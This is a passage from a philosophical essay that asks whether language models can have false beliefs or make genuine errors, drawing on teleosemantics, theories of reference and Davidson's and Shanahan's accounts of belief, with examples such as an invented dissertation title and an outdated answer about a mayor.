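That is a large concession, because it means that being an artefact doesn't stop a machine from having false beliefs if it has learned in the right way. Nicholas Shea's more recent theory can also apply to machines. As Landau and Keren describe it, functions can come from learning and design as well as evolution, provided that a system's internal states reliably help guide successful behaviour.

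### Is freezing the weights a whistle?

Fodor thought that Dretske's account needed learning to end at a sharp boundary, which it doesn't. Suppose a child is learning to recognise horses, and for now cows set off the same internal state. If the state is still acquiring its function, that function may only be to indicate that something is a horse or a cow, so calling a cow a horse isn't yet an error. It becomes an error when the learning is over and the state's function is to indicate horses. Fodor asked whether a whistle blows at the end of the practice session, and plainly nothing like that happens when children learn.

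If Dretske's account needs a point at which learning ends, a language model may have a fairly clear one. Its developers normally stop changing its weights before releasing it, and they can give the date. Users then all get the same weights, and their conversations don't alter them.

Still, some learning continues after the weights are frozen. If a user gives a large model a few examples of colour names with their computer codes, it can often produce the right codes for new colours. Coelho Mollo and Millière count this *in-context learning* as real learning. They cite research suggesting that it works like the weight changes in training, although the model keeps nothing from it afterwards. A user could paste in a report of the mayoral election, for example, and the model might name the new mayor until the end of the conversation. Developers can also train the frozen weights further, as they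 already do between pretraining and post-training. Training may therefore end several times for one model, whenever the company decides to stop. If the company had stopped a day earlier, the network would have been almost the same, so it would be odd if its states gained a definite meaning on that last day.

Perhaps Dretske doesn't need learning to end at a definite point before error is possible. In pretraining, the algorithm compares every prediction with the word that came next in the text, so there is a standard of error from the first step. Likewise, adults who correct a child provide a standard while she is still learning. But a standard can only be as specific as the corrections. If nothing in the training texts distinguishes the person who is mayor from the person the texts call mayor, freezing the weights won't settle which of the two the network learned to represent.

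### Swampman

Donald Davidson's "Swampman" thought experiment challenges any theory that makes content depend on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being, say the woman who has been abroad. If someone asks the duplicate who the mayor is, she names the former mayor in the same voice and with the same brain activity as the original. But she has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If content requires a history of selection or learning, she isn't wrong about the mayor, because she has no thoughts about the mayor. Many people find this hard to believe, since no examination could tell the two women apart.

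Shea accepts part of this result. Landau and Keren report his view that a newly created Swampman would have no settled content, but would begin to acquire it by interacting with the world, learning from feedback and developing stable patterns of success and failure. The duplicate could therefore eventually be wrong about the mayor, but not on her first day.

David Papineau, another defender of teleosemantics, replies that it is a theory of what content is in the actual world, much as "water is H2O" is a theory of what water is. Being able to imagine a clear, drinkable liquid made of something else doesn't show that water isn't H2O. This is a reasonable defence of the theory as applied to frogs and people, but it is less helpful with language models. They actually exist, so we still have to decide whether their histories are enough like ours for the theory to cover them.

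A language model could have a counterpart to Swampman. Suppose a random-number generator happened to produce a file identical to a trained model's weights. A model using those weights would produce the same invented titles and keep naming the former mayor. If a state's content depends on its history, the trained model's states might be false, while the random model's identical states would not be about anything. Shea's solution might not help much, because the random model's weights would also be frozen, so it would keep nothing it learned in a conversation.

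An ordinary copy of a model, unlike the random file, can plausibly inherit the original's functions. Companies run many copies of the same weights because the original performed well, much as we have hearts because earlier hearts pumped blood. Nobody will ever come across the random file, but imagining it helps test our views. Anyone who is sure that the two files must make the same mistakes needs something other than history to explain how those mistakes are possible.

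### What training selects for

Even if history can give a state its function, we still need to know which function a model's training provides. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that predicting text isn't enough to make a model represent the world. In his view, what a system represents depends on what it needs to keep track of to do its job. He discussed GPT-3, an OpenAI model released in 2020, which had learned only to continue text. For that job it needed to represent words and their patterns, but not skin or rashes. A medical chatbot, by contrast, has to diagnose people, and it is likely to succeed only if it represents their symptoms accurately.

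GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions in one trivia test correctly. Suppose it could say that Richard I was king of England immediately before John. Butlin points out that it might represent that John succeeded Richard, or only that sentences to that effect are common. He prefers the second explanation, partly because we would expect GPT-3 to repeat common misconceptions too. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory similarly analyses an algorithm for word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words) and argues that the embeddings represent facts about the contexts in which words appear.

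People can use a text predictor to answer factual questions, but Butlin doesn't think this changes what it represents. In his view, a use gives an artefact a *proper* function only if it influenced how someone made or modified the artefact. Otherwise, the function is *expedient*, like that of a shoe someone uses to hammer in a nail. This conflicts with Dennett's treatment of the coin detector, which acquires a new proper function when the Pepsi-Cola franchise-holder selects it, although nobody modifies it. If Dennett is right, a company might give a text predictor the function of stating facts just by choosing it to answer factual questions, whereas on Butlin's view the company would have to modify the model.

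Since then, developers have made changes of this kind. The journal version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can meet both conditions without cameras or bodies.

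They think that text can provide the information, since people write it after dealing with the world. Most of us have never encountered enriched uranium, but we can think about it because we have heard or read about it. A language model could be connected to uranium in the same way, through what people have written.

Coelho Mollo and Millière mainly rely on post-training for the selection. At that stage, people rank answers partly by their truthfulness, and some of the answers are to factual questions with only one true answer. Another program, the *reward model*, learns to predict the rankings, and training then adjusts the language model to get higher scores from it. They agree with Butlin that predicting the next token doesn't in general give a model the right kind of function. But they argue that post-training can give it the further function of producing true statements, and that a false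 answer then misrepresents the world. The disagreement is smaller than it may look, because Butlin allowed that a chatbot with a job outside language could represent the world.

In a Brains Blog post about the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. For example, a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the positions of the pieces, because this helps it predict the next move. This case is easier than the mayor's because the rules and earlier moves determine the position, whereas the mayor can lose an election without any change in the model's training text.

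### Facts, or what a rater thinks?

Human raters don't have direct access to the truth either, so they reward what they believe is true. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that pretraining gives a model representations of which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects these representations towards human beliefs rather than the world. If most raters wrongly thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, the training would reward "Sydney" and penalise "Canberra". Strictly speaking, the training rewards whatever the reward model scores highly, which is a further step away from the facts.

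This is the disjunction problem again, and pointing out that the raters are usually right doesn't solve it. A better reply is that people learn from fallible judges too. A history teacher marks an essay according to what the teacher believes about Napoleon, but we don't conclude that the pupil's beliefs are about the teacher's opinions. The pupil does have other ways to learn about Napoleon, though, and reasons to care about the truth apart from the mark. How well the reply works for a particular model probably depends on how it was trained. States that track the facts should do better than states that track popular opinion if raters look up the answers, but perhaps not if raters go by their first impressions.

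Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the Brains Blog post, raises a different objection. Engineers tune the controllers in ordinary machines until they guide the machines successfully, and humans judge the success there too, so he asks why a model's states should have meaning of their own if a controller's don't. One answer is to accept that some controllers have a very simple kind of content. Another is that human selection doesn't obviously make content derived. Shepherds bred sheepdogs for their own purposes, but a sheepdog that takes a white rock for a lamb has made a mistake, and not just relative to what the shepherd wants. Dogs could presumably see and misjudge things before anyone bred them to herd, while the network could do neither before it was trained. The comparison therefore shows only that having a human judge isn't enough to rule out meaning of one's own.

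None of this would persuade Searle, who thinks that functions themselves exist only relative to observers.

### Is the invented title an error?

If the model's only function is to produce likely text, it makes no error when it replies that Kalai's dissertation was called "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", because the title looks likely. The model could still make prediction errors. For instance, if it were predicting a page that contained the real title, the invented one would be wrong, but the mistake would be about the text of the page rather than about Kalai.

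If the model's function is to please a rater, whether an output fails depends on the rater. Someone who doesn't know the title and doesn't check may prefer a confident answer to "I don't know", so an invented title can fulfil that function, though it fails with a rater who looks it up. The outdated answer does fairly well by this standard, because anyone who rated similar answers before the election would have approved of the former mayor's name.

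If the function is to state facts, all of the invented titles are errors. The outdated answer is probably an error too, although someone could argue that training only ever rewarded the model for naming the person who was mayor at that time, which it still does. The raters approved of those answers because they were true when the model gave them, and they no longer are. The model is then like the coin detector after someone has shipped it to Panama by mistake but before anyone there adopts it for a new job, if we suppose, against Dennett, that it keeps its old job until then.

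A model may well have more than one of these functions. Dennett would probably say there is sometimes no fact about which one counts. Dretske wanted a definite answer, and if he is right that there must be one, we have to look for it in what the training rewarded and why.

Even if the model's function is to state facts, an answer can fail without any internal state being false. In the case of the mayor, training presumably strengthened some state because it carried information about who was in office, and that state now misrepresents the world. There may never have been a similar state for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Even so, a state can be false the first time it occurs. Millikan's example is the honeybee's dance, which tells other bees where to find nectar. A dance that no bee has performed before can still misrepresent where the nectar is, because evolution selected the general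 system for matching dances to places. If training has given the model a general system for matching people to their work, a new title could be false in the same way. Researchers might be able to find out whether the model has such a system by looking inside it.

But the model may also have nothing of the kind for Kalai, and only produce something that sounds like a title. When the coin detector accepts a slug, it has mistaken the slug for a quarter. If someone kicks the machine and a can falls out, the machine has also failed, but it hasn't mistaken anything for a quarter.

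## Do a chatbot's sentences say anything that could be false?

A chatbot's sentence about Kalai's dissertation may be false even if nothing inside the model misrepresents the dissertation, just as a misprinted date for Napoleon's death is false. People sometimes complain that a chatbot's output is meaningless and also that much of it is false, but these complaints can't both be right, because a sentence can be false only if it means something.

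Whether a model's replies mean anything matters for the question of belief, because they are most of the evidence we have about what it believes, if it believes anything. If the replies are meaningless, the model can't use them to express a false belief, but it might still have one, much as a dog can wrongly believe that a cat is up a tree without being able to say so.

### The dictionary circle

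Suppose someone who knows no Hungarian tries to learn it using only a Hungarian dictionary. Every word she looks up is defined in other Hungarian words, so she never finds out that one of them is the word for bread. Stevan Harnad described this difficulty in 1990 and called it the *symbol grounding problem*. Millière and Buckner point out that a language model seems to be in a similar position, since it can learn which words tend to follow which but never encounters the things they stand for. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that Searle asked whether a computer could understand its symbols, while Harnad asked the slightly different question of how the symbols could mean anything in the first place.

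In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model can't escape this circle by reading more text. Text gives it only the *form* of language, meaning the marks themselves. To learn what the marks mean, it would have to work out what the writers were trying to say, and it has no contact with the things they were writing about. Bender and Koller therefore claim that predicting text "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning".

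Grindrod thinks this is too quick, because statistical analysis can uncover information that is not explicit in the data. In one well-known set of word embeddings, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", although nobody had labelled the words as masculine or feminine. Researchers have also found information about parts of speech, and about which expressions refer to the same thing, inside an early language model called BERT. But these are still relations between words, and Grindrod remarks that a model would probably predict an artificial language impressively well even if its words stood for nothing. So these results show that models learn a great deal about language, but not that the words they produce refer to anything outside it.

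Perhaps a chatbot's sentences can be meaningful even if the chatbot hasn't learned what they mean. A printing press has learned nothing, but its pages are meaningful. Bender and Koller's argument is about what a model can learn, so it doesn't show that the model's outputs are meaningless unless words need a producer who knows or intends their meaning.

### Does meaning need an intention?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words mean something on a particular occasion only if someone produces them with the right kind of intention, and that language models can't have such intentions.

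Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of Sita, who sees a shape in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they assume that is what she means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If that is right, "bat" meant the animal because she intended it to, although her listeners had every reason to understand it differently. Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either of them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think there is no fact about which reading is correct unless a speaker has one in mind.

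They extend this to words that aren't ambiguous. Marks and sounds mean nothing by themselves, and the same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages. Conventions narrow this down, but a speaker has to be following a particular set of them. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English. The intention doesn't have to be conscious or sophisticated, so small children can have it. In Sita's case, it is enough that a thought about the animal explains why she says "bat".

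The example of the bat shows that a speaker's intention can settle what a sentence means, but not that a sentence without such an intention means nothing. The misprint suggests that it can still mean something. The printed sentence seems to be false, because the English convention for "1812" applies even when the printer makes a slip. If meaning always followed intention, the sentence would either be true, because it would mean 1821 as the author intended, or have no meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that someone at least intended the rest of the sentence, while a chatbot's reply may have no such intention behind it.

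### Could a model have the intention?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that a model can't have even this modest kind of intention. Its tokens are often common fragments of text rather than units of meaning. They also say that "bat" has the same vector (the list of numbers that the network works with) whether it stands for an animal or for sports equipment. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, so in their view nothing in it represents its inputs as language. Training also teaches it only to predict tokens. When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she says that the F train goes to a station nearby because she remembers that it does. On their account, a model has no memories of trains or universities, only of which tokens occur together.

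The claim about "bat" is true only of the first stage of processing. Millière and Buckner explain that a model then repeatedly adjusts each token's vector based on the surrounding text. By the later layers, "bat" in a sentence about caves should have a different vector from "bat" in a sentence about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still say that any set of vectors is open to many interpretations, but the same seems true of patterns of firing in a brain. The blogger anotherpanacea, in *Denotation Without Answerability*, similarly objects that a step-by-step account of neurons wouldn't mention intentions either, and people have them. This doesn't show that models have intentions, only that we can't rule them out just because a description of the machinery doesn't mention them. If training can give a model's states the function of tracking the world, as Coelho Mollo and Millière think,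 the claim that a model remembers only tokens is also in doubt.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that random sampling can make a model answer the same question inconsistently. This is a good reason to doubt that the invented title expresses any settled thought, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the outdated answer does, because the model names the same person every time.

### Why meaningless sentences might still be useful

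Anyone who says chatbots produce meaningless strings has to explain why millions of people seem to learn things from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye borrow an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling across sand happens to leave a trail that looks like a sentence. Someone who sees the trail will read it automatically, even if she watched the ant make it. In effect, she pretends that a competent speaker of English wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result *ersatz meaning*, and they think chatbot outputs have only this kind of meaning.

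The pretence can be worthwhile. If a user asks whether any mammals can fly and the chatbot replies that a bat is a mammal that can fly, the user will take "bat" to mean the animal, because the reply is relevant and likely to teach her something only if it does. She may well end up with a true belief, but she hasn't learned it from testimony, since nobody has told her anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave open how she comes to know it.

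They also avoid calling outputs both meaningless and false by describing hallucinations only as sentences that are false "on their most natural interpretation". A thermometer with a broken scale can similarly mislead even people who don't think of it as making claims.

### Meaning from the history of a word

A model may not need intentions of its own if a word can get its meaning from its history. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue for this by appealing to *externalism*, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from them, a student called Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this to her teacher, she says something false, because Gödel proved it. But her claim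 is still about Peano, even though her only belief about him is wrong, because her use of the name is connected to him by a chain of earlier uses that goes back to people who knew him.

This example helps anyone who thinks chatbots make real errors, because it shows that someone can refer to a thing while knowing almost nothing about it. A model's ignorance therefore doesn't by itself stop its words from being about the world. Bender and Koller assumed that the model receives only form. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the forms it receives have a history, because people had already used those words to talk about things.

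Kripke, whose work inspired this view, added that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think any such intention must be very undemanding, perhaps no more than an intention to belong to a community of speakers, and they see no clear argument that a model couldn't have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that belonging to a community doesn't settle which kind of bat someone means.

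Other philosophers try to do without the intention. Steffen Koch defends the causal approach in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), and Millière and Buckner report his view that a model's design can take the place of an intention. Kripke's condition was meant to ensure that a name keeps its reference as it passes from one speaker to another. Developers secure the same continuity by building a model to reproduce the patterns in its training text, so it is unlikely to start calling an aardvark "Napoleon" for no reason. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's uses of names belong to the human chains, but holds that its outputs can be true or false because of what its designers intended. Green's reply to Koch, *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), calls the causal strategy needlessly controversial and, Koch reports, prefers an approach inspired by the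 philosopher J. L. Austin.

In *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025), Pepp goes further than Koch. According to Millière and Buckner, she thinks that people sometimes refer to things involuntarily, that young children can use names competently, and that mechanical repetition is enough to pass on a name's reference. Emma Borg holds that a model's sentences have their standard English meanings because the model defers to the community that uses them. She doesn't think this gives the model any original intentionality. On her view, a chatbot's reply can therefore be false even though the chatbot understands nothing.

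All these accounts need a way to deal with ambiguous names. Hattiangadi and Schoubye mention a theory on which a name refers to the main source of the information that a system associates with it. If a famous boxer were the main source for "Muhammad", a chatbot that told some other Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. In a conversation, however, the user's words often determine whom a name refers to. Someone who asks about Adam Kalai's dissertation has already used the name for a particular person, and the name in the model's reply refers to that same person. Hattiangadi and Schoubye seem to allow for this when they discuss the word "tall", since they set aside cases in which the output relies on an earlier prompt.

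### Users of words and thinkers of thoughts

Grindrod suggests that much of the debate relies on the wrong kind of theory. Philosophers have usually asked whether models meet the conditions for having meaningful thoughts, such as a suitable history of learning. He doubts that models do. He finds it odd that post-training, which he considers a marginal procedure, should determine whether there is meaning, when models such as GPT-3 already produced impressive text without it. But he thinks an output can be meaningful even if the model has no meaningful thoughts, because speakers of a language rely on a system of meanings that already exists.

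Grindrod illustrates this with Gareth Evans's account of names. *Producers* deal directly with a name's bearer and add to what the community knows about it. *Consumers* store some of this information and use the name without ever meeting the bearer. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that a language model is a consumer of every name it uses. Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in the practice of using a name, but Grindrod leaves this requirement out.

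The outdated answer fits this account well. Reporters and residents in the city are producers of the former mayor's name. After the election they change what they say about him, but the model still has the information it stored in the spring. The model is a consumer that no longer receives information from the producers, like the woman who spent the year abroad.

Grindrod also applies Millikan's theory to language. Millikan thinks we keep reproducing words and grammatical forms because they are useful to both speakers and hearers. The function of a declarative sentence, for example, is to give the hearer a belief. A sentence's meaning depends on this history of use, not on what is going on in the speaker's mind, so a sentence can be meaningful even when it gives nobody a true belief. The ant's trail has no such function, because the usefulness of English words had nothing to do with the ant's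 route. Grindrod argues that this usefulness does help to explain a model's output, because the model has learned from a vast record of when people found those words worth using.

### A library that writes new sentences

So far this mostly explains how single words could keep their meaning. But chatbots also write sentences that nobody has written before, and it isn't obvious that a new sentence can borrow its meaning too. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) try to explain how it could. Their view, *bibliotechnism*, treats a language model as a technology for passing on what people have written, like a library or a photocopier, with no beliefs or intentions of its own.

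If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier and the machine copies it by accident, the name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to him. Lederman and Mahowald say that the original words have *basic* meaning and the copy has *derivative* meaning, which it gets from its causal connection to the original. A program that picks single words at random from a large collection of texts would also be copying meaningful words. But if it happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", Lederman and Mahowald judge that the sentence as a whole would mean nothing. Nothing in the process connects the words to each other the way a writer does when composing a sentence.

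Another imaginary program takes a sentence and replaces each name with a different one. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might print "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps nobody had thought of it before, but Lederman and Mahowald consider it meaningful. The program copies the name from one place and the structure from another, and reliably preserves the grammar of the original.

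They argue that a language model preserves what they call *intelligibility*, which is more demanding than grammar. A sentence is intelligible if someone could understand it by following the conventions of English. Models trained on intelligible text overwhelmingly produce intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. So a model's output depends on the intelligibility of its training text, and in their view this dependence makes a new sentence cohere.

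A false sentence can be as easy to understand as a true one. A model that prints "Shakespeare was born in 2023" gets the date wrong but still passes on the meanings of the words. Lederman and Mahowald would have more reason to doubt that its outputs were meaningful if it answered questions about Shakespeare's birth with nonsense. Their view therefore allows a model's output to be false, much like the misprint, without any false belief behind it.

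Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model isn't sensitive to intelligibility as such. If people had spoken a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings, their texts could have had the same statistics, and a model trained on them would then have had the same weights and produced the same strings. This is probably true, but a photocopier would also have made the same marks if the words had meant something else, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful. A photocopy made in that community would have had the meaning its words had in the local language, and Lederman and Mahowald can say the same about the model's output. The better objection is that a model changes its source material far more than a photocopier does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that someone who copied a book by hand carelessly enough would eventually fail to preserve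 what it said.

### Names that nobody has used before

Lederman and Mahowald raise a difficulty for their own view. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and give some facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The description fits Robespierre, and the name seems to refer to him. But if the model did the task properly, nobody in the training text had called him this, so the name can't have inherited its reference from there. The problem is harder if a model draws a picture out of typed characters and names its parts, because those parts didn't exist until the model made them.

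Human intentions at other points don't seem to explain why a model's words refer. Lederman and Mahowald expect that models could do the task about as well without post-training, which counts against the intentions of the people who rank answers during it. It would also be strange if reference depended on a model's creators intending its words to refer, much as the makers of a thermometer intend its readings to report temperatures that nobody has thought about in advance. One team could build a model to calculate the probabilities of sentences and another could build the same model as a chatbot, and only the second team's model would then produce meaningful names. The user's intention can't be the source either, if a random process could generate the same prompt.

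Lederman and Mahowald think the reader is the most promising source of meaning for a chatbot's sentences, although this risks making too many things meaningful. They imagine a frog that evolved to croak on nights before rain, and whose croak sounds like the word "rain". People could use the croak to predict the weather, but it wouldn't be a word of English.

If the model itself had intentions, it could introduce a name just as a person does, and Lederman and Mahowald use this to support an interpretationist case for crediting models with beliefs and intentions. Pepp suggests something less demanding, a basic ability to have a particular thing in mind, which comes before language. One could also keep the library view and deny that the new names mean anything. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this, though it means accepting that some text that looks meaningful is meaningless.

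### Does the invented title name anything?

"Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" looks like another new name. Its words are familiar, but a title doesn't name a work by describing it, so a novel called *The Lighthouse* needn't have a lighthouse in it. The title also differs from "Marion Starlight" in an important way, because Robespierre existed and fitted the description, whereas no dissertation by Kalai has the invented title.

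Even so, the model's original answer is probably false rather than empty. Suppose it reads "The title of Adam Kalai's dissertation is 'Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning'." This sentence *mentions* the invented title but doesn't use it to name anything. It is about Kalai's real dissertation and gives it a title it doesn't have. It would be false even if the quoted words were gibberish, just as "The title of his dissertation is 'Blorf'" is false. So the problem of new names doesn't arise yet, and someone who thinks invented names are meaningless can still say the answer is wrong.

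The problem arises if the user then asks for a summary, and the model replies that "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" has five chapters. The title now functions as a name. It might refer to Kalai's real dissertation under the wrong title, just as people can use "Bill" to talk about a neighbour called Bob if he was introduced to them as Bill by mistake. In that case, the reply is true if the real dissertation has five chapters. Or the title might refer to nothing. Some philosophers would then call the reply false because no such dissertation exists, and others would say that it is neither true nor false.

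We could ask a person which dissertation they had in mind, but for a model that has no intentions we have only the conversation, which introduced the title as that of Kalai's dissertation. This favours interpreting the reply as being about the real dissertation. The conversation wouldn't help if a user asked for a paper on some topic and the model made up an author, title and journal, because there might then be no real paper for the title to refer to.

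### Who or what is wrong about the mayor?

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, none of the replies says anything, so neither the invented title nor the outdated answer is false, and the three titles don't contradict each other. The only person with a false belief would be a reader who trusts the output, such as the woman who has just come home and asks a chatbot who the mayor is.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye recommend interpreting a chatbot's output in whichever way is likely to teach the reader most. This makes the outdated answer harder to classify. Someone who already knows the election result could take it as a report of who was in office in the spring, and it would then be true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept this, since they think there is no fact about what the output really means. But it follows that when researchers mark a chatbot's answers as right or wrong, they are marking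 their own interpretations of them.

For those who think the meaning is borrowed, the invented title is false in the ordinary way, but the outdated answer may not be. If someone photocopies a March newspaper in December, its report of who is mayor isn't false even if the mayor has since changed, because the copy is still about March. If the model's answer gets its meaning from the same newspaper reports, perhaps it is about March too.

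The best reply is that the model produced a new sentence, rather than copying an old one, to answer a question somebody asked in December about who is mayor now. Koch's appeal to design could help here, because companies build chatbots to answer users' questions. But Grindrod admits that anyone who wants to explain a model's output without intentions still has a great deal of work to do on words whose reference depends on context, such as "that", and the present tense depends on context too. The invented title is therefore the easier case for this side, because that answer is false whether it is about March or December, while the outdated answer is false only if "is" refers to the time of the question.

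## What does a false belief need beyond a false representation?

A clock that stopped at ten past four shows the wrong time for most of the day, but it doesn't believe that it is ten past four. So even if training has given a model a state that misrepresents who the mayor is, the model may not have a false belief about the mayor.

People also have many representations that they don't believe. The woman who spent the year abroad could imagine that the former mayor lost an election, or hope so, or suppose so to work out who would have won. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers points out that we can't understand a system just by finding out which propositions it represents, because it might believe a proposition, have it as a goal or only suppose it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) describes truth as the standard of correctness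 for beliefs in particular. A false belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with imagining something false.

A false belief is defective in a way that a false daydream is not, but a wrong clock reading is defective too. Clocks don't have beliefs, so a believer must need something more, and philosophers disagree about how much more.

### A coin and an empty pocket

Donald Davidson thought that nothing can have beliefs unless it understands that a belief can be mistaken, and that this understanding requires language. He applied this view to an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, in which a dog chases a cat towards an oak tree. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple, but the dog doesn't notice and barks under the oak. Most people would say that the dog falsely believes the cat is in the oak, but Davidson denied that it believes anything at all.

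In "Rational Animals", Davidson supposes that he believes there is a coin in his pocket. He empties the pocket, finds no coin and is surprised. A loud noise could startle him even if he had no expectations, but to be surprised about the coin he has to notice the contrast between what he believed and what he believes now, not just change his belief. He therefore comes to believe that his earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief.

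Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

1. Anything that has propositional attitudes (such as believing, hoping or wanting something to be so) has beliefs.
2. Anything that has beliefs has the concept of a belief.
3. Something has the concept of a belief if and only if it can be surprised.
4. Anything that can be surprised has language.
5. So anything that has propositional attitudes has language.

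Roskies thinks experiments have shown that surprise doesn't require language. The psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy, put it behind a screen, and then added a second toy while they watched. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys and apes also look longer at outcomes that violate their expectations. Roskies suggests that an infant could be surprised without words, by comparing a mental image of two toys with the scene in front of it and trusting the scene.

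Davidson could reply that the infants notice a mismatch but don't form any belief about their earlier belief. Roskies asks what he means by "the concept of a belief". He might mean what psychologists test by asking a child where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were away. Children usually pass this test at about four, but two-year-olds already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", so on this reading children have beliefs before they have the concept. Some experiments suggest that infants understand false beliefs much earlier, but then the concept doesn't require language. If he means only an understanding that the world may differ from how one takes it to be, Roskies thinks infants and many animals have it. He might also mean an ability to ascribe mental states to others. Here she cites an experiment in which low-ranking chimpanzees approached food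 only when a dominant animal couldn't see it. She thinks Davidson's argument seems convincing because readers take the concept to be undemanding when he says that belief requires it, and demanding when he says that it requires language.

This is a strong objection to the claim about language, but a weaker one to the idea that a believer must be able to register that it was wrong, which infants apparently can do and clocks can't. That idea matters more for chatbots than the claim about language, because they produce words easily. By "language" Davidson meant the ability to express one's own thoughts and understand other people's, so we can't tell whether a chatbot has language in his sense just from how much text it produces.

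### Can a coding agent be surprised?

A *coding agent* is a language model connected to tools that let it write a program, run it and read the result. Suppose a coding agent writes a program to sort a list of dates and outputs "This should work." The program crashes. The agent then outputs "I assumed that every date included a year, but some don't," and corrects the program. This looks a lot like Davidson's example because it has an expectation, a discovery, and a sentence that describes the expectation as false.

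A few lines of code could respond to a program's failure by trying the next one on a prepared list until one ran, and nobody would call that surprise. The coding agent does more than this, because its correction depends on what went wrong. But programmers often write "I assumed" after an error message, so a model trained on their writing might well produce those words even if it had never assumed anything about years.

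We could look for other effects of the assumption. If the agent had been assuming that every date had a year, we would expect it to predict, before running the program, that the program would work on the whole list, and to check other code that relied on the same assumption after the crash. If it did neither, the sentence about assuming would look like one more piece of likely text, but if it did both, it would be harder to say what it lacked for a false belief, apart from the feeling of surprise.

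The agent might already meet Roskies's undemanding standard. Its first output predicted success, the computer reported failure, and it changed the program to fit the report. This is close to what she thinks the infants do, provided the agent has states that represent the program at all. Davidson would want to know whether it had a belief about its earlier belief. We can't settle this by citing the words "I assumed", because we are trying to find out whether such words express beliefs.

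(Engineers also use "surprise" for a model's giving a low probability to the word that comes next in a text. But the model need not represent its earlier prediction as false, so this isn't surprise in Davidson's sense.)

Neither running example gives much evidence of surprise. If a user tells the chatbot that the title it gave for Kalai's dissertation is wrong, it may apologise and produce another title. But the apology is good evidence of surprise only if the chatbot wouldn't also have apologised when told that a correct title was wrong. A model that keeps naming the former mayor would meet Davidson's condition only if it could recognise from the new mayor's name that it had been wrong.

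### Something to check against

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2022) requires less of a believer than Davidson does. For Shanahan, a believer needs some way to check its beliefs against the world and revise them when the evidence goes against them, but it doesn't need a concept of belief.

Shanahan imagines Alice asking Bob which country is south of Rwanda. Bob thinks it is Burundi, and a simple chatbot gives her the same answer. Bob could check a map, ask someone who has been there or argue the matter out with Alice, but the language model inside the chatbot can only calculate which words are likely to come next. In Shanahan's view, knowing that "Burundi" is a likely continuation of a sentence about Rwanda's southern neighbour isn't the same as knowing where Burundi is. He compares the first to knowing that "little" comes after "Twinkle,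 twinkle", where there is no fact about the world to know.

He distinguishes this "bare-bones" model from the whole system that developers build around it. He thinks ascribing beliefs to the bare model is a confusion. Ascribing them to the whole system at least makes sense, although he doesn't think a simple question-answering chatbot has any. The word "belief" becomes less misleading if the system can consult outside sources, and perhaps if it can check claims against images or act in the world through a robot. He doesn't rule out that some such system could literally have beliefs.

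Many systems in 2026 meet more of this condition than the simple chatbot. They can search the web, accept photographs, run code and respond to the results. With web search, the chatbot that gave the outdated answer would probably find a report of the election and name the new mayor. The report would have changed its answer, which is at least part of what Shanahan asks for.

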